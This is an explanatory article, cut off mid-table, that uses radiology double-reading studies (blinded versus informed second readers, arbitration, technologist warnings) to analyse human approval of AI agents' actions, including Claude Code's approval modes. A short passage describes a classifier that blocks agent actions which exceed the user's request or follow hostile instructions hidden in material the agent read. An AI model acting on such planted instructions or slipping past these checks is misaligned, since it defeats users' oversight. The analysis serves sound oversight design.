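# What second-reader studies in radiology teach about human approval of AI agents' actions

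## Double reading in screening and approval steps for AI agents

In double reading, two qualified readers each judge the same mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast) before a screening programme clears a woman or calls her back for further tests. Programmes use it to find cancers that one reader would miss. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that runs commands, edits files or moves data on someone's behalf. At an approval step, the agent must wait for a person to allow or refuse its next action.

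Double reading and approval steps both add a second check after a first judgement, and in both the second checker spends most of the time on harmless cases. The comparison is useful because screening programmes eventually learn which women had cancer, so researchers have been able to count for decades how many cancers the first reader missed and how many of those the second reader caught.

### From mammogram to follow-up

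The English programme invites women every three years from the age of 50 up to their 71st birthday. A radiographer takes two images of each breast, one from above and one from the side. The first reader, a radiologist or a specially trained radiographer, compares them with any earlier mammograms and records an opinion in the programme's database. In Scotland, the reader chooses one of four opinions: return to routine screening, repeat the images because their quality is poor, recall because the woman reported symptoms, or recall because the images show a possible cancer (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023, *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*). Recall, which Dutch papers call "referral", means calling a screened woman back for further tests.

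A second reader then judges the same images. England's official guidance, *Breast screening: guidance for image reading* (2024), requires this second reading but doesn't specify whether the second reader may know the first reader's decision. In a blinded second reading, the second reader cannot see the first decision, while in an informed one (papers often say "non-blinded") they can see it before deciding, which changes their own decision. The English software offers blinding as an option, though the paperwork accompanying a case can reveal the first opinion. The Scottish software blinds the second reader by default but lets them look up the first reader's opinion and identity.

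If both readers clear the mammogram, the woman gets a normal result. If both want to recall her, the next step depends on the country. In England she is usually recalled directly, while in Sweden and Norway the case first goes to a meeting to decide whether she needs further tests (Gommers, Abbey and colleagues, 2024, *Modeling Radiologists' Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading*).

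Disagreements go to arbitration, in which a third reader or a group settles the case. When the readers discuss the case, the process is usually called consensus. In England, a single arbitrator must work at consultant level and take part in the clinics that examine recalled women. Scottish arbitrators see both earlier opinions along with the images. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (2026) lists three routes in Dutch practice: the second reader looks again knowing the first reader's decision, the two readers try to agree, or the images go to a third reader.

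A recalled woman attends an assessment clinic, where staff take further X-ray views, usually add an ultrasound scan, examine her, and take a tissue sample with a needle (a biopsy) if the findings call for one. The NHS Breast Screening Programme's *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment* notes that most recalled women do not have cancer, but that recall causes significant anxiety. Before the responsible clinician closes a case without a biopsy, a second clinician reviews it.

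Women with a normal result return to routine screening, so the programme learns of a missed cancer only later, if at all. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screen and before the next one. Programmes use these cancers to count misses, but not all of them are misses. According to the English guidance, *Breast screening: reporting, classification and monitoring of interval cancers* (2024), screening finds cancer in about 9 of every 1,000 women, and about 3 more per 1,000 have an interval cancer. Around 80% of interval cancers were not visible on the earlier mammogram, 13% showed changes so subtle that most readers would have passed them, and 7% were cancers that most readers would have caught. To classify them, at least two reviewers independently judge the earlier images before they look at the ones from the time of diagnosis.

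Sensitivity is the share of real cancers that a check catches. Here it is 75% (9 cancers out of 12) if every interval cancer counts as a miss, but about 98% if only the 7% of them do. The first figure measures the whole screening test, including what X-rays cannot show, while the second is closer to a measure of the readers. Anyone comparing a reader's misses with those of a person approving an agent's commands has to know which misses the figure includes.

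### Where programmes use two readers

Most European countries and Australia's programme use double reading. De Vries and colleagues call double reading with an arbitrator the European standard. The United States relies mainly on one reader. *Saving Women's Lives* (National Academies, 2005) described double reading there as common but not required, and less frequent than in other countries. In a more recent editorial, breast imaging specialists Solveig Hofvind and Christoph Lee wrote of a "single-reader paradigm" in the United States (reported in Radiology Business, *More proof that US radiologists must abandon the 'single-reader paradigm'*). They acknowledged that many people there consider a second reader too expensive.

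National policies on double reading of mammograms have changed over time. A table of policies in 1995, *Policies on Number of Views and Double-Reading for Population-Based Mammography Screening Programs*, lists the United Kingdom among the countries without routine double reading. Finland, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden already had it and settled disagreements by consensus. Iceland and Japan also had it, but they used the more suspicious of the two readings.

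The standing objection to double reading is the labour it requires. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) points out that a second reader doubles the labour in a job where the vast majority of images are negative. Programmes are now testing whether software can do part of that work. In November 2026, England announced a three-year trial with nearly 700,000 women (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*).

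### From an agent's proposal to a person's approval

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an approval step with several settings, which are described in its documentation as of late 2026. Suppose a user asks the agent to free up disk space in a project. The model reads some files and then writes a shell command, a line of text that the operating system will execute, to delete a folder of old logs. In Manual mode, the program pauses and shows the user the command, which runs only if the user allows it. The command's output then goes back to the model, which proposes the next action. The program also pauses before most actions that edit files or reach the network.

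Users can make some of these decisions in advance by writing rules that always allow, block or require approval for a certain kind of command. They can also let the agent edit files freely inside the project folder and review the changes afterwards instead of approving each one first.

Plan mode moves the decision earlier. The agent reads files, may run commands to explore, and writes a plan, but by default it cannot edit the project's source code until the user approves the plan. The user can approve the plan and let the work proceed without routine prompts, approve it but review each edit, or send it back with comments. The user can also edit the plan in a text editor before the agent starts.

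Approving a plan is a different judgement from approving a single action because the person sees different information. A prompt to approve a deletion shows the exact command and folder, but much less about theacceptable risk. Deleting the folder is harmless if an earlier step backed it up, but serious if that step failed. A plan shows the direction of the work, so the reader can notice that the agent has misunderstood the task. But the agent has not yet written most of the commands, so the reader cannot check them for errors such as a wrong folder name. Approving a plan also takes one decision, whereas approving each step might take fifty.

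Claude Code also has an auto mode, in which a classifier (a separate AI model) decides whether routine actions may run, instead of a person. It blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, target systems it does not recognise, or seem to follow hostile instructions hidden in something the agent read. In recent versions, interactive sessions start in auto mode by default. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and advises against using it in place of review for sensitive operations. A user who approves a plan and chooses auto mode therefore judges the work once, when approving the plan, and leaves the remaining judgements to the classifier.

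In an approval step, the agent takes the place of the first reader. Proposing a command amounts to accepting it, even though the agent doesn't explicitly label it "safe" or "dangerous". The person who reads the approval prompt therefore always knows the first decision, which makes their review an informed second reading. Users approve nearly everything these prompts show them.

### When both checks miss

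A second check is worth what it catches among the cases that the first check let through. Let m1 be the first check's miss rate, the share of dangerous cases it lets pass, and m2 the second's. If the misses were statistically independent, so that a miss by one made a miss by the other neither more nor less likely, both would miss a share m1·m2. In general they are not independent, and the share that gets past both is

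m1·m2 + r·√(m1(1−m1)·m2(1−m2))

where r is the correlation between the two checks' misses. The formula is exact and follows from the definition of correlation. Score each check 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The covariance of the two scores is the probability that both are 1, minus m1·m2. Correlation is that covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a score that equals 1 with probability m is √(m(1−m)). Solving for the probability that both miss gives the expression above.

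If two checks each miss 20% of dangerous cases, the first term is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% and the square root is 16%. When the misses are independent, r is 0 and 4% of dangerous cases get past both checks. At r = 0.5, the share rises to 4% + 0.5 × 16% = 12%. If the second check copies the first, r is 1 and the share is 20%, the same as with no second check.

An independent second check catches 80% of the cases that the first check missed. A second check with r = 0.5 catches 40%, and one that copies the first catches none. But the second checker would score 80% in all three situations if tested alone on a full set of cases. A test of how well people recognise dangerous commands in general is therefore a poor guide to how many they will catch among the commands that a capable agent has already let through.

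A less accurate second check can leave fewer dangerous cases uncaught than a more accurate one if its misses are less correlated with the first check's. If the second check misses 40% of dangerous cases, twice as many as in the example, but its misses are independent of the first check's, the two together miss 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. With the more accurate second check and r = 0.5, they miss 12%. The correlation can even be negative, when one checker is good at exactly the cases the other misses.

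Readers' errors can be correlated because one reader copies the other or because some cases are hard for everyone. Blinding does nothing about the second cause. The model that Gommers and colleagues fitted to screening data accounts for it by adding a number for the reader's general tendency to recall to a number for how suspicious the image looks, then converting the sum into a probability of recall. Two readers who never communicate still share the second number, so their misses are correlated across images, even though the model treats their decisions on any given image as independent.

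As an invented example, suppose three quarters of cancers are conspicuous and each reader misses 5% of them, while the remaining quarter are faint and each reader misses 65%. Each reader then misses 20% of all cancers. Both readers miss 0.25% of the conspicuous cancers and about 42% of the faint ones, or nearly 11% overall. That is well over twice the 4% expected if their misses were independent. The correlation between their misses is about 0.42, even though the readers have had no contact.

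The correlation cannot be calculated from individual scores. Gommers and colleagues had to fit their model to both the disagreements between pairs of readers and each reader's recall rates, because many values of the correlation would have fitted the recall rates equally well. In the example with two 20% miss rates, the checks disagree on 32% of dangerous cases if they are independent, on 16% at r = 0.5, and on none if one copies the other. Frequent disagreement makes work for arbitrators and may raise doubts about training, as de Vries and colleagues note, but very high agreement suggests that the second reader adds little.

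### What happens when the checks disagree

Double reading needs a rule for combining two opinions into one decision. The rule affects both sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy cases, or safe actions, that the check lets through). There are three common rules.

Under the first rule, the programme recalls a woman if either reader flags her mammogram. The programme misses a cancer only if both readers miss it, so sensitivity rises. But every false alarm by either reader leads to a recall, so specificity falls. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) describe this loss of specificity as unavoidable under the rule and arbitration as a way to limit it.

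Under the second rule, the programme recalls a patient only if both readers flag the image. False alarms become rare because both readers have to raise the same one. Sensitivity drops below that of a single reader because the programme now misses a cancer if either reader does.

Arbitration, the third rule, falls between the other two. When the readers agree, their decision stands, and a third judgement settles the remaining cases. An arbitrator who sees only disputed cases cannot find a cancer that both readers passed, so sensitivity cannot exceed that of the first rule. But the arbitrator can clear healthy women whom one reader wanted to recall. The English image-reading guidance makes the same point and lets services with high recall rates send agreed recalls to arbitration too.

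The table shows how the rules perform if each of the two checks has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and the arbitrator judges four out of five disputed cases correctly. In the right-hand column, the correlation of 0.5 applies to false alarms as well as to misses.

| Rule | Independent errors: sensitivity / specificity | Correlation 0.5: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 80% / 95% | 80% / 95% |
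| Act if either objects | 96% / 90.3% | 88% / 92.6% |
| Act only if both object | 64% / 99.8% | 72% / 97.4% |
| Arbitrate disagreements | 89.6% / 97.9% | 84.8% / 96.4% |

With independent errors, arbitration beats a single check on both measures by a wide margin, but the advantage shrinks as errors become correlated. If the second check copies the first, every row of the table reads 80% and 95%, because there are no disagreements to arbitrate. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2022) describes a practical form of this problem. Where agreed recalls skip arbitration, a second reader who copies the first reader's recall also prevents a third reader from overturning it.

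Some programmes save labour by showing the second reader only some of the cases, and which cases they show determines how the two readings are combined, even if nobody states a rule. The Canadian Partnership Against Cancer explains in *Improving ACRs* (abnormal call rates) that a second reader who sees only the mammograms judged normal will tend to raise the number of recalls, while one who sees only the abnormal ones will tend to lower it. An approval step for an AI agent resembles the first arrangement, because the person sees only the actions the agent wants to take and can stop any of them with a single refusal. The step can therefore stop dangerous actions that the agent would have taken, but the person will also refuse some safe ones. Because the person never sees the actions the agent decided against, the step cannot correct an agent that is too cautious.

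### Skill and willingness to raise an alarm

A screening check can catch more cancers either because it has become better at telling women with cancer from women without it, or because it now flags women on weaker evidence. The usual way to separate these causes is to imagine that a reader gives each image a suspicion score and recalls every woman whose score exceeds a decision threshold. The reader's ability is how far apart the scores of women with and without cancer lie, and a lower threshold means the reader is more willing to recall.

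Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Suppose the scores of healthy and sick women follow two bell curves of equal width, and the reader starts at 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If the reader lowers the threshold until specificity is 90%, sensitivity rises to about 89%, even though the reader is no better at telling sick women from healthy ones.

Under the "either objects" rule, part of the gain from a second check comes from a lower threshold for objecting. In the table, two readers with a correlation of 0.5 reach 88% sensitivity at 92.6% specificity. On the bell-curve assumption, a single reader who accepted the same number of false alarms would reach about 85%. So about five of the eight points gained over one reader at the original threshold come from a greater willingness to object. The second reader adds much more when the readers' errors are independent.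 The pair then reaches 96%, while a single reader at the same specificity would reach about 88%.

English screening programmes separate skill from threshold by plotting each reader's cancer detection rate against their recall rate. A reader who finds more cancers than the national average and recalls fewer women is discriminating well. A reader who is above average on both may only have a low threshold, and the guidance advises such readers to review their false alarms. A reader who is below average on both may have a high threshold. Above-average recall with below-average detection suggests a problem of skill.

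A third measure, positive predictive value, is the share of recalled women who turn out to have cancer. The detection rate equals the recall rate multiplied by the positive predictive value, a relationship that Geertse, Tetteroo and colleagues (2025) use in *Applying the "positive predictive value–recall diagram" to monitor performance and provide recommendations*. Under the Dutch targets for a woman's first screen, recalling 5% of women with a predictive value of 14% finds 7 cancers per 1,000 women screened. A team that recalled 10% with a predictive value of 7% would find just as many cancers but send twice as many women for tests.

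Predictive value also depends heavily on how rare the dangerous cases are. In a group of 10,000 women of whom 70 have cancer, a reader with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity recalls 56 women with cancer and about 497 without it, a predictive value of 10%. If only 7 of the 10,000 had cancer, the same reader's predictive value would be about 1%. Similarly, when an agent rarely proposes anything dangerous, most of the actions a person refuses will be safe, even if that person judges well.

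For the same reason, a rise in refusals is hard to interpret. Users who refuse twice as many commands after a training course may have learned to recognise the dangerous ones, or the course may just have made them nervous. They would stop more dangerous commands in either case, so the evaluator also has to count the safe commands they refused.

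## Hiding or showing the first reader's decision

In a 1967 monograph on errors in radiology, Smith used the term "alliterative error" for a mistake that passes from one radiologist to the next. If the first overlooks an abnormality or overstates the importance of a harmless one, the second may do the same. Smith argued that this happens because radiologists often read the earlier report before making up their minds and then tend to agree with it. The error is also called "satisfaction of report", and the American Roentgen Ray Society cites a ranking that puts it fifth among the causes of diagnostic error. The online reference work Radiopaedia recommends interpreting the images before opening any earlier reports.

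Kim and Mansfield (2014), in *Fool me twice*, reviewed the charts of patients with delayed diagnoses and found that radiologists had often repeated the same mistake over several examinations. But it is hard to tell from a chart review whether the later radiologists copied the earlier report or missed the abnormality because it was hard to see. To separate these explanations, researchers have to compare second readers who can see the first decision with similar readers who cannot. Breast screening programmes in the Netherlands and England have provided two large comparisons of this kind.

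### Alternating months in the Netherlands

When Dutch screening still used film, second readers tried not to look at the first reader's report before deciding, but they could see it. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* describes full blinding as too complex for screening practice at the time, but digital mammography later made it feasible.

*Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* (Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues, 2015) compared the two methods on 87,487 mammograms taken in the south of the country from July 2009 to July 2011. The programme alternated monthly between blinded and informed second reading, with 44,491 mammograms in the blinded group and 42,996 in the informed group. It recalled every woman whose mammogram the two readers disagreed about. The researchers then collected the results of the recalled women's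 further tests, and data on any interval cancers in the next two years.

Sensitivity was 83% with blinded reading and 76% with informed reading. Blinding also raised the recall rate, from 2.8% to 3.3%, and the share of all screened women who had a false alarm, from 2.2% to 2.6%. For every 1,000 women screened, blinded reading led to 0.9 more cancers found and 0.6 fewer interval cancers, but also 4.4 more recalls.

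Sensitivity differed significantly between blinded and unblinded reading, but the cancer detection rate did not (7.4 per 1,000 women with blinding, 6.5 without). The detection rate depends partly on how many women in each group happened to have cancer. Sensitivity adjusts for that number and also counts interval cancers as misses, and these were rarer after blinded reading.

Since the programme recalled a woman if either reader objected, some of the gain may have come from second readers objecting more often, without being better at recognising cancer. However, about one in five of the extra recalls found a cancer (0.9 out of 4.4), close to the 22% to 23% for all recalls. If second readers had only accepted weaker evidence, the yield should have been clearly lower. But the figure of 0.9 is imprecise, and later data from the same region suggest a lower yield. *Impact of the second reader on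 screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed 99,013 mammograms that all had a blinded second reading. The second readers recalled 612 women whom the first readers had cleared, and 82 of them (13%) had cancer.

Those 82 cancers were about a third of the 250 that the first readers had missed, including interval cancers. Many of the others were probably invisible on the mammogram. The cancers the second readers found were also less aggressive on average. Of the invasive ones, 59% were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of the invasive cancers the first readers found. Some of the cancers the second readers found might never have harmed the woman, so detecting them may be worth less than detecting those the first readers found.

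Blinding also led to more biopsies of harmless findings. Weber, Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015) found in *Comparison of the diagnostic workup of women referred* that, among women who turned out not to have cancer, ultrasound-guided needle biopsies rose from 1.4 to 2.6 per 1,000 screens and X-ray-guided biopsies rose from 4.7 to 5.9.

### What the Dutch second readers copied

The Dutch researchers later analysed a slightly smaller set of 84,927 mammograms from the same two years. Disagreements accounted for 57.2% of recalls with blinded reading (830 of 1,452) and 29.1% with informed reading (346 of 1,188).

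With blinded reading, the two readers agreed on 14.4 recalls per 1,000 women and disagreed on 19.2. With informed reading, they agreed on 20.2 and disagreed on 8.3. Second readers who could see the first reader's decision to recall apparently endorsed some recalls that they would otherwise have disputed. In this programme, that made no difference to the women, because one reader's decision to recall was enough.

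The loss of sensitivity must therefore have another cause. Informed reading produced about 5 fewer recalls per 1,000 women. Under the Dutch rule, that can only happen if first readers recall fewer women or if second readers add fewer recalls of their own. If first readers behaved the same way in both kinds of month, seeing the first reader's decision led second readers to overrule about 5 fewer clearances per 1,000 women. At least 6 of the 19 disagreements must have been recalls by the first reader alone, so blinded second readers could have overruled at most about 13 clearances per 1,000 women. A drop of 5 would be more than a third of that number.

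The assumption about first readers could be wrong, because they may have judged differently in months when they knew a colleague would see their decision. But the monthly alternation makes it unlikely that a difference between the women, or between the teams of radiologists, explains the result.

### Adding a third reader to the Dutch data

The researchers also tested what would have happened if the programme had sent disagreements to arbitration. A third radiologist looked at the disputed mammograms afterwards and decided whether to recall each woman. With blinded reading, arbitration would have cut the recall rate from 3.4% to 2.2% and raised the predictive value from 22.3% to 31.2%. But it would also have lowered sensitivity from 83.2% to 76.0%, because the third reader decided not to recall some women who had cancer.

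In *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues tried a narrower form of arbitration on the same mammograms. The third reader settled a disagreement only if the reader who wanted the recall had put the finding in BI-RADS category 0. BI-RADS is a standard scale for grading mammograms, and Dutch screening uses category 0 for findings that need more images but are not very suspicious. Only about 7% of the women recalled in this category had cancer.

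| Disagreements sent to a third reader | Blinded: recall / sensitivity | Informed: recall / sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None (all recalled) | 3.4% / 83.2% | 2.8% / 76.0% |
| Low-suspicion only | 2.8% / 81.2% | 2.5% / 74.6% |
| All | 2.2% / 76.0% | 2.3% / 72.7% |

In the table, blinded reading with arbitration of low-suspicion findings has the same recall rate as informed reading without arbitration, 2.8%, but its sensitivity is about five percentage points higher. Blinded reading with full arbitration has the same sensitivity as informed reading without arbitration, but its recall rate is about a fifth lower. A greater willingness to object would not produce either result, so the blinded pairs were probably better at distinguishing women with cancer from women without it.

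The arbitration was simulated, though, so the third reader's decisions had no consequences for any woman and might have been different if they had. The researchers also did not test statistically whether blinded reading with arbitration was better than informed reading with arbitration.

### Fixed settings in England

In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper and colleagues used data on 1,119,191 women screened at 43 English centres between December 2012 and November 2014. All the centres sent disagreements to arbitration, and some also sent agreed recalls. Readers, rather than the researchers, decided whether the second reading was blinded. The first reader could choose a software setting that displayed "Entered" instead of the first opinion, and the second reader could change the setting. Second readings were nearly always blinded at 14 centres and nearly always informed at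 23, while the other 6 centres were mixed. About a third of the women had a blinded second reading.

When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, second readers who couldn't see that decision disagreed with it in 38.6% of cases. Those who could see it disagreed in 33.0%, about one-seventh less often. In a statistical model that adjusted for the woman's age and for differences between readers and centres, the probability that the second reader would also recall a woman attending her first screen was 69.8% when the first decision was hidden and 74.7% when it was shown.

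When the first reader had cleared the woman, the second reader's probability of recalling her was 2.33% when blinded and 2.32% when informed. Seeing that the first reader had cleared a woman therefore had no measurable effect on the English second readers, although seeing that the first reader had recalled her made them more likely to agree. The margin of error for both figures is roughly 2.1% to 2.5%, so a small effect is possible, but one as large as the Dutch counts imply would have been noticeable.

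The finding about alarms is also more convincing because there was no difference after a clearance. If second readers at the informed centres had simply been more willing to recall women, they should also have recalled more of the women the first reader had cleared.

### Copied recalls and arbitration

At centres that arbitrate only disagreements, a second reader who copies a recall costs the woman a third reading, which might have cleared her.

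In the English counts, informed second readers reviewed 39,407 recalls by first readers. If they had disagreed as often as blinded readers did, they would have disagreed with about 2,200 more of these recalls, or 3 for every 1,000 women screened.

The final outcomes differed as we would expect from this. After arbitration, the English centres recalled 3.96% of women with blinded reading and 4.16% with informed reading. Cancer was found in 22.1% of the women recalled after blinded reading and 20.6% of those recalled after informed reading, so blinding went with slightly fewer false alarms. Sensitivity, the share of cancers caught, was almost the same, at 82.4% with blinding and 82.6% without.

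Blinding may not have caused this improvement, however. First readers recalled 5.09% of women when the second reader was blinded and 5.35% when the second reader was informed. They decided first, so they cannot have copied the second reader. Cooper and colleagues note that first readers may have judged differently because they knew a colleague would see their decision. The blinded centres may also have had more experienced readers or served different populations.

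These differences between first readers are large enough to account for the better outcomes. In both groups, the centres recalled about 78 women for every 100 that the first reader had wanted to recall. The predictive value of the first readers' own recalls was higher where second readers were blinded (15.8% compared with 14.5%), which is about the same proportional gap as in the final results. These rough comparisons do not adjust for age or screening history. Still, they suggest that little of the improvement in final outcomes can be explained only by second readers copying recalls when they could see them.

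The six mixed centres allow a partial check because each used both blinded and unblinded reading. Among their 179,573 women, the odds of recall were about 12% lower with blinded reading, similar to the result for the whole data set. But readers there chose when to use blinding, and those who chose it may have been more careful in other ways. The evidence that English second readers copied some recall decisions they could see is therefore stronger than the evidence that blinding them improved the programme's results.

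### Why the two countries' results differ

Hiding the first reader's decision from the second was associated with more recalls in the Netherlands and fewer in England. The rule for handling disagreements can explain much of this difference, because it determines what happens when the second reader copies the first.

| What the informed second reader copies | If all disagreements lead to recall | If all disagreements go to arbitration |
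|---|---|---|
| A recall they would have disputed | No change, because one objection is enough | Recall without arbitration, which might have cleared the woman |
| A clearance they would have overruled | The woman misses a recall | The woman misses arbitration, which might have recalled her |

Under the Dutch rule, a second reader who copies the first reader's decision affects the outcome only when that decision was to clear, so blinding can add recalls and catch more cancers. Copied recalls also affect the outcome under the English rule. If copied recalls are the main effect of informed reading, blinding should reduce recalls, as it appeared to do.

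Arbitration also reduces the gain in sensitivity from blinding. When a blinded second reader finds a cancer that the first reader missed, the patient is recalled only if the arbitrator agrees. In the Dutch simulation, sending all disagreements to a third reader narrowed the gap in sensitivity between blinded and informed reading from 7.2 percentage points to 3.3. Differences between English centres could easily mask a gap of that size.

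The decision rule does not explain why a visible clearance seems to have influenced Dutch second readers and not English ones. Part of the reason may be that the Dutch researchers compared the same units in alternating months, while most of the English comparison was between different centres. Some English second readers may also have paid little attention to the first opinion when their software displayed it, but nobody recorded how they used it. English second readers also performed better than first readers under both settings, perhaps because senior staff more often read second. If so, they had less reason to defer to a colleague's clearance.

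The studies also differed in what happened when a second reader objected to a clearance. In the Dutch study, the objection alone sent the woman for hospital tests, while in the English study it sent the case to arbitration, where someone else could correct a mistake. The arbitration step may have made English readers more willing to object to a clearance they could see, though neither study tested this.

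### Warnings from the people who take the images

In the Netherlands, the technologists who take mammograms also check them for signs of cancer. They mark the location and type of anything suspicious, and for years radiologists got a visual and audible warning as soon as they opened those images. *Added Value of Prereading Screening Mammograms for Breast Cancer by Radiologic Technologists*, by Geertse, Setz-Pels and colleagues, reports a test of this arrangement between September 2017 and May 2019. The programme hid the warnings in alternate months, when it screened 53,291 women, and showed them in the other months, when it screened 56,305. Every mammogram had a blinded second reading, and disagreements went to arbitration.

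The programme recalled 2.1% of women when it hid the warnings and 2.4% when it showed them. The predictive value was 30.6% with hidden warnings and 26.2% with visible ones. Cancer detection was nearly identical, at 6.5 and 6.4 per 1,000 women.

In *From training to audit* (Geertse, 2026), most of the extra recalls were of women whose mammograms the technologists had flagged. Technologists flagged 2.5% of mammograms both in the months when radiologists could see their warnings and in the months when they could not. The radiologists recalled 44.5% of the flagged women when the warnings were visible and 32.8% when they were hidden. Among women without a warning, they recalled 1.35% in the visible months and 1.25% in the hidden months, a difference that could be due to chance. If the absence of a warning had reassured the radiologists, they should have recalled fewer of these women when warnings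 were visible.

This is the same asymmetry as in England, but the study's design is stronger because the monthly alternation means that differences between centres cannot explain the result. The influence worked differently here, because both radiologists saw the same warning. A false warning could push both towards the same unnecessary recall even though neither knew the other's decision, and their agreement would then keep the case out of arbitration.

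The hidden warnings still contained useful information. Every six weeks, a supervising radiologist reviewed the cases that a technologist had flagged and the radiologists had cleared. The group with hidden warnings had 900 such cases. The supervisor recalled 51 of the women, and 19 had cancer. Eleven of the 19 had suspicious calcifications, which are small deposits of calcium. In the group with visible warnings, the same kind of review led to only two recalls and found one cancer.

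The figure of 6.5 cancers per 1,000 women includes those 19. Without the later review, the group with hidden warnings would have had a detection rate of 6.2. The study therefore compared showing a warning at the start with using it after the radiologists had decided. Using the warning later found about as many cancers with fewer recalls, although the study was too small to detect a modest difference in detection rates. It also had no data on interval cancers, and only two supervisors made the later decisions, so their thresholds may have influenced the result.

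The Dutch programme has since changed its procedure so that radiologists read the images first, then see any warning from the technologists and can change their decision (Geertse, in Lorenz, 2021, *Prereading of Screening Mammograms by Technologists May Not Improve Interpretation*). Geertse said research was still needed to show whether this works better. Some radiologists had complained about the number of warnings, and she considered the technologists "sometimes too sensitive".

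### Seen alarms and seen clearances

Alarms have more influence partly because they carry more information. In the English blinded group, about 1.1% of women had a cancer that was found at screening or within the next three years. The figure was 16% among women the first reader recalled and 0.3% among those the first reader cleared. A second reader who learns of a recall has good reason to look again. Learning of a clearance changes much less, because the second reader already expected the woman to be healthy.

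A second reader who is influenced by the first reader's suspicion may be acting sensibly, since anyone who had to decide alone would want to know that a competent colleague was worried. But if that suspicion contributes to the second reader's decision to recall, and the programme treats the two decisions as independent evidence, it counts the same suspicion twice.

An approval prompt always shows a clearance and never an alarm, so for approval steps it matters most how seeing a clearance affects the second reader. The evidence conflicts. English second readers overruled clearances equally often whether or not they could see the first reader's decision, but the Dutch counts suggest that seeing a clearance prevented many objections. The technologist study somewhat supports the English result, though a technologist not giving a warning is a weaker signal than a radiologist deciding to clear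 a woman.

If people respond to an approval prompt as the English readers did to a clearance, knowing the agent's choice does little harm to their judgement. If they respond as the Dutch readers apparently did, they will approve some commands that they would have refused had they not known the agent chose them. To distinguish these possibilities, an experiment could ask two similar groups to judge the same set of dangerous and safe commands, and tell only one group that the commands are requests from an agent.

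## Settling disagreements between readers

A second reader who cannot see the first reader's decision disagrees with it more often than one who can, and the programme has to settle each disagreement. Most women whose mammograms are disputed do not have cancer, so whoever settles the case mainly has to recognise false alarms without dismissing the occasional cancer. England's *Arbitration guidance*, which rests on expert opinion, treats this as a different skill from reading mammograms and stresses good specificity.

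### Fewer recalls and more cancers in England

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018) examines what second readers and arbitrators contribute, using a year of routine records for 805,206 women at 33 English centres. First readers wanted to recall 4.76% of the women. Recalling everyone whom either reader flagged would have raised the rate to 6.19%. With arbitration, the centres recalled 4.08%, fewer than the first readers alone would have recalled.

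Second readers flagged 11,562 women whom the first readers had cleared. Arbitration then cleared 16,994 of the 49,857 women whom at least one reader had flagged. As a result, about 5,400 fewer women went for further tests than would have if the first readers had decided alone.

The centres found 7,055 cancers, and in 627 of these cases (8.9%) only the second reader had flagged the mammogram, or one extra cancer for about every 1,280 second readings. A single reader could not have achieved both results just by changing their decision threshold.

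But the net gain is probably smaller than 627, because arbitrators sometimes dismiss a cancer that the first reader flagged, as the third reader did in the Dutch simulation. In such a case, a first reader working alone would have recalled the woman, but her cancer isn't in the English figures because nobody found it at the time.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) found such losses in a study at two London centres, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. They asked new pairs of readers to repeat the arbitration of old cases. The original screening had found cancer in 352 of the women, and the new arbitrators would have dismissed 26 of them. At the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, they would have dismissed 8 of 169. These decisions again had no consequences for the women, but if arbitrators nationally dismissed cancers at a similar rate,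 this would offset a noticeable part of the second readers' contribution.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also caution that a single reader might not perform like a first reader in a team.

### The value of the extra cancers

The cancers that only the second reader flagged were less advanced than the others. Of these, 30.5% were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts, compared with 22.0% of the rest. The invasive cancers that only the second reader flagged were smaller, averaging 14.2 mm instead of 16.7 mm, and had spread to fewer lymph nodes. Yee reports in *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?* that 32.3% of these invasive cancers were of the lowest grade, compared with 24.7% of those the first readers flagged. The cancers that Dutch second readers flagged were also of lower grade.

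A second reader who finds a small, low-grade cancer may have caught it before it could spread. The cancer may also be overdiagnosed, meaning that it would never have harmed the woman if left undetected, and she then has unnecessary surgery or other treatment. *Review of the Evidence on the Use of Arbitration or Consensus* (Hackney, 2016) cites an independent review led by Michael Marmot, which estimated that UK screening prevents about 1,300 deaths from breast cancer each year, while about 4,000 women are treated for a condition that would never have harmed them.

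More recent research on the English programme puts overdiagnosis much lower, at 3.7% of the cancers that screening finds (Queen Mary University of London, *Benefits of NHS breast screening programme outweigh the small risk of overdiagnosis*). At that rate, about 260 of the 7,055 cancers in the English data would be overdiagnosed. Even if all 260 were among the 627 that only the second reader flagged, more than half of the 627 would not be overdiagnosed. The Marmot review's higher estimate doesn't support the same conclusion.

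The grades of the DCIS cases also suggest that many of the extra cancers were worth finding. Of the DCIS cases that only the second reader flagged, 56.9% were high-grade, the kind most likely to become invasive. How much the extra cancers matter depends on whether finding them prevents deaths. The University of Warwick's POSTBOx study is investigating this by linking English screening records to cancer registrations and deaths.

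### Disagreements in Norway

In Norway, two radiologists score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer) without seeing each other's scores. If either gives a score of 2 ("probably benign") or higher, they discuss the case and decide whether to recall the woman. If they cannot agree, they consult a third radiologist.

*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) followed 487,118 women for two years after a screening between 2006 and 2017. The table groups the women by their initial scores, with 2 or higher counted as positive.

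| Initial scores | Women | Recalled | Recalled women with cancer | Interval cancers among women not recalled |
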